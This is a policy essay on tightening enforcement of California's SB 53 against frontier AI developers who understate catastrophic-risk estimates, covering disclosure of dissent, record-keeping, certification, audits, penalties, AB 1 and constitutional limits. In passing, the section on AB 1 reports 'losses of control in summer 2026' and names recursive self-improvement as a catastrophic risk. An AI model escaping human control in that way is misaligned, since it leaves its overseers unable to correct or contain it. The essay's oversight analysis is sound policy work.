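SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to deter a large developer from shading its risk estimates, and the evidence of shading stays inside the company. Legislators could raise the penalty easily enough, but to get the evidence they would need rules that make a company write down its estimates, show them to outsiders or have an executive vouch for them.

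### Publishing the range and the dissent

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires large developers to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. These summaries can leave out how much a company's own experts disagreed.

A stricter rule would require the company to publish every assessor's estimate, its method of combining them and any dissenter's reasons. The fictional developer would have to list 2, 4, 8, 10 and 15 percent beside its conclusion. It could still conclude that the risk was 2 percent, but readers would see that it had chosen its most optimistic assessor's estimate. If it left out the 15 percent, the Attorney General could penalize the omission without proving what anyone believed.

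American property insurers already work under a similar rule. An insurer must estimate the claims it has not yet paid and set aside money for them, and it can look more profitable by shading the estimate downwards. Its actuary therefore sends state regulators a confidential summary of the actuary's own estimate or range, the amount the company set aside, and the difference. A regulator can see whether an insurer always picks the bottom of the range. But the actuary has to report a single best estimate only if there is one. The same gap arises when a developer never combines its assessors' answers, because it then has no single estimate to report.

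An estimate can mislead readers by leaving out dissent. In October 2002, a classified American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the classified text included its reasons. The public version left out that dissent, so its readers could not tell that the government's analysts were divided.

The main drawback of such a rule is that it would hurt candid companies. Advocacy groups already quote developers' warnings against them in court, and they would quote the 15 percent figure too. Assessors who expected newspapers to report their answers might also move them towards the middle, though the rule could let assessors stay anonymous.

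A company could evade the rule by choosing five optimists, asking only one person, or letting the assessors talk until they agreed on 2 percent. Legislators could require a minimum number of assessors who answer separately, including some from outside the company, but the company would still choose most of them.

### Records made before the conclusion

SB 53 requires a large developer to keep the full version of what it publishes, but not the work behind it. A legislature could require each assessor to write down an estimate, with reasons and a date, before seeing a draft of the report. The company would then have to record its best estimate before its lawyers and communications staff began writing, and log who later changed the figure and why.

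Suppose a manager at the fictional developer wants to publish a risk estimate of 2 percent after the company has recorded one of 8 percent. The manager must enter a reason in the log. A manager who wrote "We need to release in May" would be admitting that the estimate was lowered to meet a schedule, and the assessors could contradict a false technical reason. An investigator who obtained the log would have most of the evidence needed for a case.

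Medical research offers some evidence that recording choices early makes it harder to pick whatever is convenient later. A drug trial measures many outcomes, and researchers used to be free to emphasize whichever looked best. Around 2000, they began having to register their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments and found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials from before the change, compared with 2 of the 25 from after it. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that fall.

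Keeping these records would cost little, but people who expect a subpoena may write less frankly, or settle on a number in conversation before anyone writes anything down. A company could also have its lawyers commission the assessment and then claim attorney-client privilege over it. A statute could reduce these problems by imposing a separate duty to keep the records and letting a court presume that a missing record would have counted against the company.

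### An officer's signature

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is willful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

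Investors' reactions to the first certifications were mixed. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no sign that share prices depended on who had certified. Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose slightly when their executives certified. This suggests that investors value a signature more when outsiders find the accounts hard to check, and frontier developers are at least as hard to check as banks.

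Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied how companies managed their reported earnings before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Accountants must make judgments, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and companies had increasingly used these to make their profits look better. They did so less after the act passed. This practice is the closest accounting equivalent of shading an estimate, so the decline is encouraging. However, companies then did more to raise reported profits by changing how they ran the business, for instance by cutting research spending just before the end of a quarter. The study also can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the act's other reforms or the shock of the accounting scandals.

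An officer tried over a Sarbanes-Oxley certification can escape conviction by blaming subordinates. Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial over one, ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a later civil case, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

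Whether the certificate covered shaded estimates would depend on its wording. If the fictional developer's head of safety had to certify only that the published estimate was reasonable, she could truthfully sign for 2 percent, but not if the certificate said "this is the company's own best estimate, and I know of no higher one that we have left out". That statement could be checked against the company's files without settling how large the risk is.

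A company could respond by giving the job to someone who knows little. Many listed companies guard against this by having junior managers certify their parts of the accounts to the executives above them, and a law could require each assessor to do the same. Officers who feared prison might also insist on an estimate higher than the company believed, or one too vague to be wrong.

### Auditors the company does not choose

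In July 2025, a California legislative committee added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 over the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), but the legislature dropped them later that year. It returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 813, a law on independent verification organizations, which passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Johnson writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

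An auditor could catch shading by reading the five answers, seeing that the company had settled on 8 percent, and reporting that the published figure was not the company's own. The auditor would not have to decide whether the true risk was 2 or 8 percent. This takes access to internal files and staff more than expertise in biological weapons, though an auditor with that expertise could also judge whether the 8 percent was sound.

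An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much depends on who hires the auditor. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) had auditors assigned by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, with other inspectors rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

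The researchers changed several things at once, so the lottery alone may not explain the result. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a risk estimate. The experiment still gives good reason to distrust an audit by a firm that the developer picks and can drop.

Audits expose trade secrets to more people and require specialists who are already scarce. A company could also hide important discussions from the auditor, so an audit works best alongside a duty to keep records.

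### Penalties that grow with the company

The European Union already links its maximum fine to turnover. If California copied the EU's figure of 3 percent of turnover, the effect would vary greatly by company. The table assumes, as in the earlier example, that a developer gains $60 million by publishing a risk estimate of 2 percent instead of 8 percent.

| Annual revenue | Penalty at 3 percent | Chance of punishment that would cancel the gain |
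|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $15 million | None is high enough |
| $5 billion | $150 million | 40 percent |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 4 percent |

A smaller company might gain less from shading, which would make the penalty more effective against it than the table suggests. But a start-up with a powerful model and no sales would owe nothing. Legislators could avoid this by basing the penalty on research spending or, as SB 1047 would have done, on the cost of training the model. A developer could also hide revenue in an affiliate unless the law counted the whole group's revenue.

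A large penalty for an honest mistake would also frighten companies into silence, and the Constitution forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offense. Both are reasons to reserve the highest penalties for companies that knew their statement misrepresented their own estimate.

### Assembly Bill 1

California legislators proposed several of these ideas on December 7, 2026. Assembly Bill 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rename and strengthen SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes its main requirements:

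- Developers would assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it.
- The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. SB 53 generally allows 15 days.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

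The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections and widen the definition of a reportable incident to include the losses of control in summer 2026. The public has relied largely on companies' voluntary disclosures about those incidents.

AB 1 would define a large frontier developer by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, instead of by revenue of more than $500 million. This would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue. If the bill keeps SB 53's rule that only large developers owe penalties, it would also close most of the gap that lets these start-ups lie without risking a penalty.

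The bill has a section on penalties, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill gives no penalty amounts and mentions no change to the false-statement ban or the good-faith exception.

Other parts of AB 1 would extend the reach of the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even if the ban's wording stays the same. According to Mowshowitz, the bill lowers the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 computing operations, so the ban would apply to more companies. It also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as a catastrophic risk. A claim such as Anthropic's, that its research was not yet going twice as fast, would then fall much more clearly within the ban.

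For the fictional developer, the assessment before internal use would probably matter most, because it would come months before release, when the company had less reason to want a low number. If the company recorded 8 percent in January and published 2 percent in June, it would have to explain what it had learned in between. An embedded evaluator could ask about the change without waiting for a subpoena or a whistleblower. The evaluator's usefulness would depend largely on whether it may read internal messages, attend meetings and publish what it finds.

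Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to adopt its views. Banking supervisors have long had this problem with examiners stationed inside banks. When the state assigns evaluators, it is harder for a developer to reward a friendly one with more work, but the evaluator can still hope for a job at the developer.

AB 1 has powerful backers. Mowshowitz lists the California Department of Justice as a co-sponsor and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas as a co-author. The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode also sponsor it. Some employees of the companies it would regulate welcomed it in a personal capacity, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hoped that Google would support it. Mowshowitz also strongly endorsed the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical flaws.

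Opponents can draw on arguments that business groups made against similar rules. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's case against a package of New York City AI bills in October. The Chamber objected to overlapping penalties that would create "substantial litigation risk and uncertainty", and to rules that would bind companies before anyone had written the standards. The second objection has some force against AB 1 if regulators do not specify what a proper risk assessment must contain. Mowshowitz also expects critics to say that the bill protects the biggest laboratories from competition, but he rejects this because its main restrictions fall on those laboratories.

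State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. It would make developers report monthly how they divide computing power between safety research and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Those reports would consist mostly of facts, which leave less room for shading than risk estimates do.

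Both are still bills. The legislature does not start work in earnest until January 4, 2027, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign them. They could change a great deal before reaching him, as SB 53 did in its last weeks in the legislature.

### Punishing a false statement

The First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as people's, including some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Six justices voted to overturn the law, but for different reasons. Four said that falsity alone does not remove a statement from constitutional protection. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, preferred a less demanding test but warned that laws against false claims about subjects such as history and the social sciences could suppress true statements.

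The justices left room for laws against fraud, perjury and lying to officials, which prevent a definite harm. The false-statement ban is closer to these laws than to the medal law, because it covers only material statements by certain companies about their own dangerous products. A developer could reply that the ban requires no victim and applies to any remark, anywhere, on a subject of intense public debate.

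The state's position is much stronger if the statement is commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it is misleading. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize an advertiser for making a health claim without a reasonable basis, even if the advertiser sincerely believes it. A page that promotes a model to customers is plainly commercial speech, while a chief executive's essay on human extinction probably is not. A system card falls between the two because it helps customers choose a model but also contributes to a scientific argument. The Nike ruling favors the state, because the California Supreme Court treated the company's statements about its factories as commercial speech even outside advertisements.

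For the fictional developer, the distinction between fact and opinion would matter as much as the setting. A court could safely punish the claim that no assessor went above 5 percent, because the company knows it is untrue. "Our best estimate is 2 percent" is also a factual claim, because it describes what the company concluded. A court could therefore uphold a penalty for shading without any official deciding how dangerous AI is.

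A penalty is harder to defend if the company sincerely believes the risk is 0.1 percent but the state considers that estimate unreasonable. SB 53's good-faith exception does not cover this case. Supporters of a penalty can argue that people who might die from a model deserve at least as much protection as people who buy vitamins. Critics can answer that officials should not decide which scientific views are reasonable when experts disagree so widely, especially if the officials want to regulate the speaker. The critics have the better case outside commercial speech. A legislature could meet much of their objection by penalizing a sincere estimate only if the company misdescribed the evidence or the work behind it.

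### Compelling an estimate

Different rules apply when the state makes a company speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are far stricter when the state makes a company express an opinion.

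In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state described the reports as transparency about the companies' own policies. The court held that the reports would force companies to take positions on controversial questions, so it applied its most demanding test and found that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. In February 2025, California agreed not to enforce that part.

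Weeks before the X ruling, the same court had blocked a duty even closer to a catastrophic risk assessment. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) required online businesses to report how their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan to reduce the danger. The court held that this compelled companies to give opinions, even though the public would not have seen the reports. SB 53 differs in an important way, because it concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than lawful speech that children might read, but a forecast of those risks is still not a statement of fact.

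Later rulings have been more favorable to laws that require factual disclosure. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices, including what led to large increases. In November 2025, it temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change, but let a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions go ahead. The order was brief and did not finally decide whether either law is valid. Still, the court treated a duty to report measured or calculated emissions more favorably than a duty to assess risk.

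These cases suggest that California could require the fictional developer to publish its five answers if they already exist, because it is a fact that one assessor wrote 15 percent. The developer could object that AI catastrophe is controversial and that the number would alarm people. The state would reply that nobody disputes what the assessors wrote. A duty to estimate a probability is more vulnerable to challenge, because a company may sincerely think that no meaningful number exists.

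If the state can require companies only to disclose existing estimates, a company can avoid making any. A rule that compels companies to make estimates is harder to evade, but it is also harder to defend in court because a company can call the estimate compelled opinion. Embedded evaluators avoid much of this problem because they can write their own conclusions without the company having to say anything. A developer could still challenge their access as an unreasonable search.

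### Attempts to override state law

The federal government could end the state experiments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says it has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A developer would raise the same objection to a duty to publish estimates.

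In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Obernolte also proposed federal oversight of frontier AI in another House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Congress had passed neither bill by early December, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

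OpenAI proposed a different bargain that June. Congress would write state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into federal law and then bar the states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The same rules would then bind companies and protect people in every state. But a federal law could copy the duty to publish and leave out the ban on misleading statements.

Supporters of a national standard argue that developers build one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. That argument is weaker while the state laws resemble each other. The California, New York and Illinois laws all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The case for a national standard would be stronger if California alone required embedded evaluators. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads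 the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the House draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call.

In December 2026, SB 53 remained in force, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was monitoring whether developers complied with it, according to White. If Congress adopted the House draft's wording, California would probably lose the power to require risk assessments or place evaluators inside developers. It would have a good argument for keeping the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every business and does not target AI. The state could then still sue over a misleading estimate, but it would have to find the company's real estimate without the records and inspectors that AB 1 could provide.
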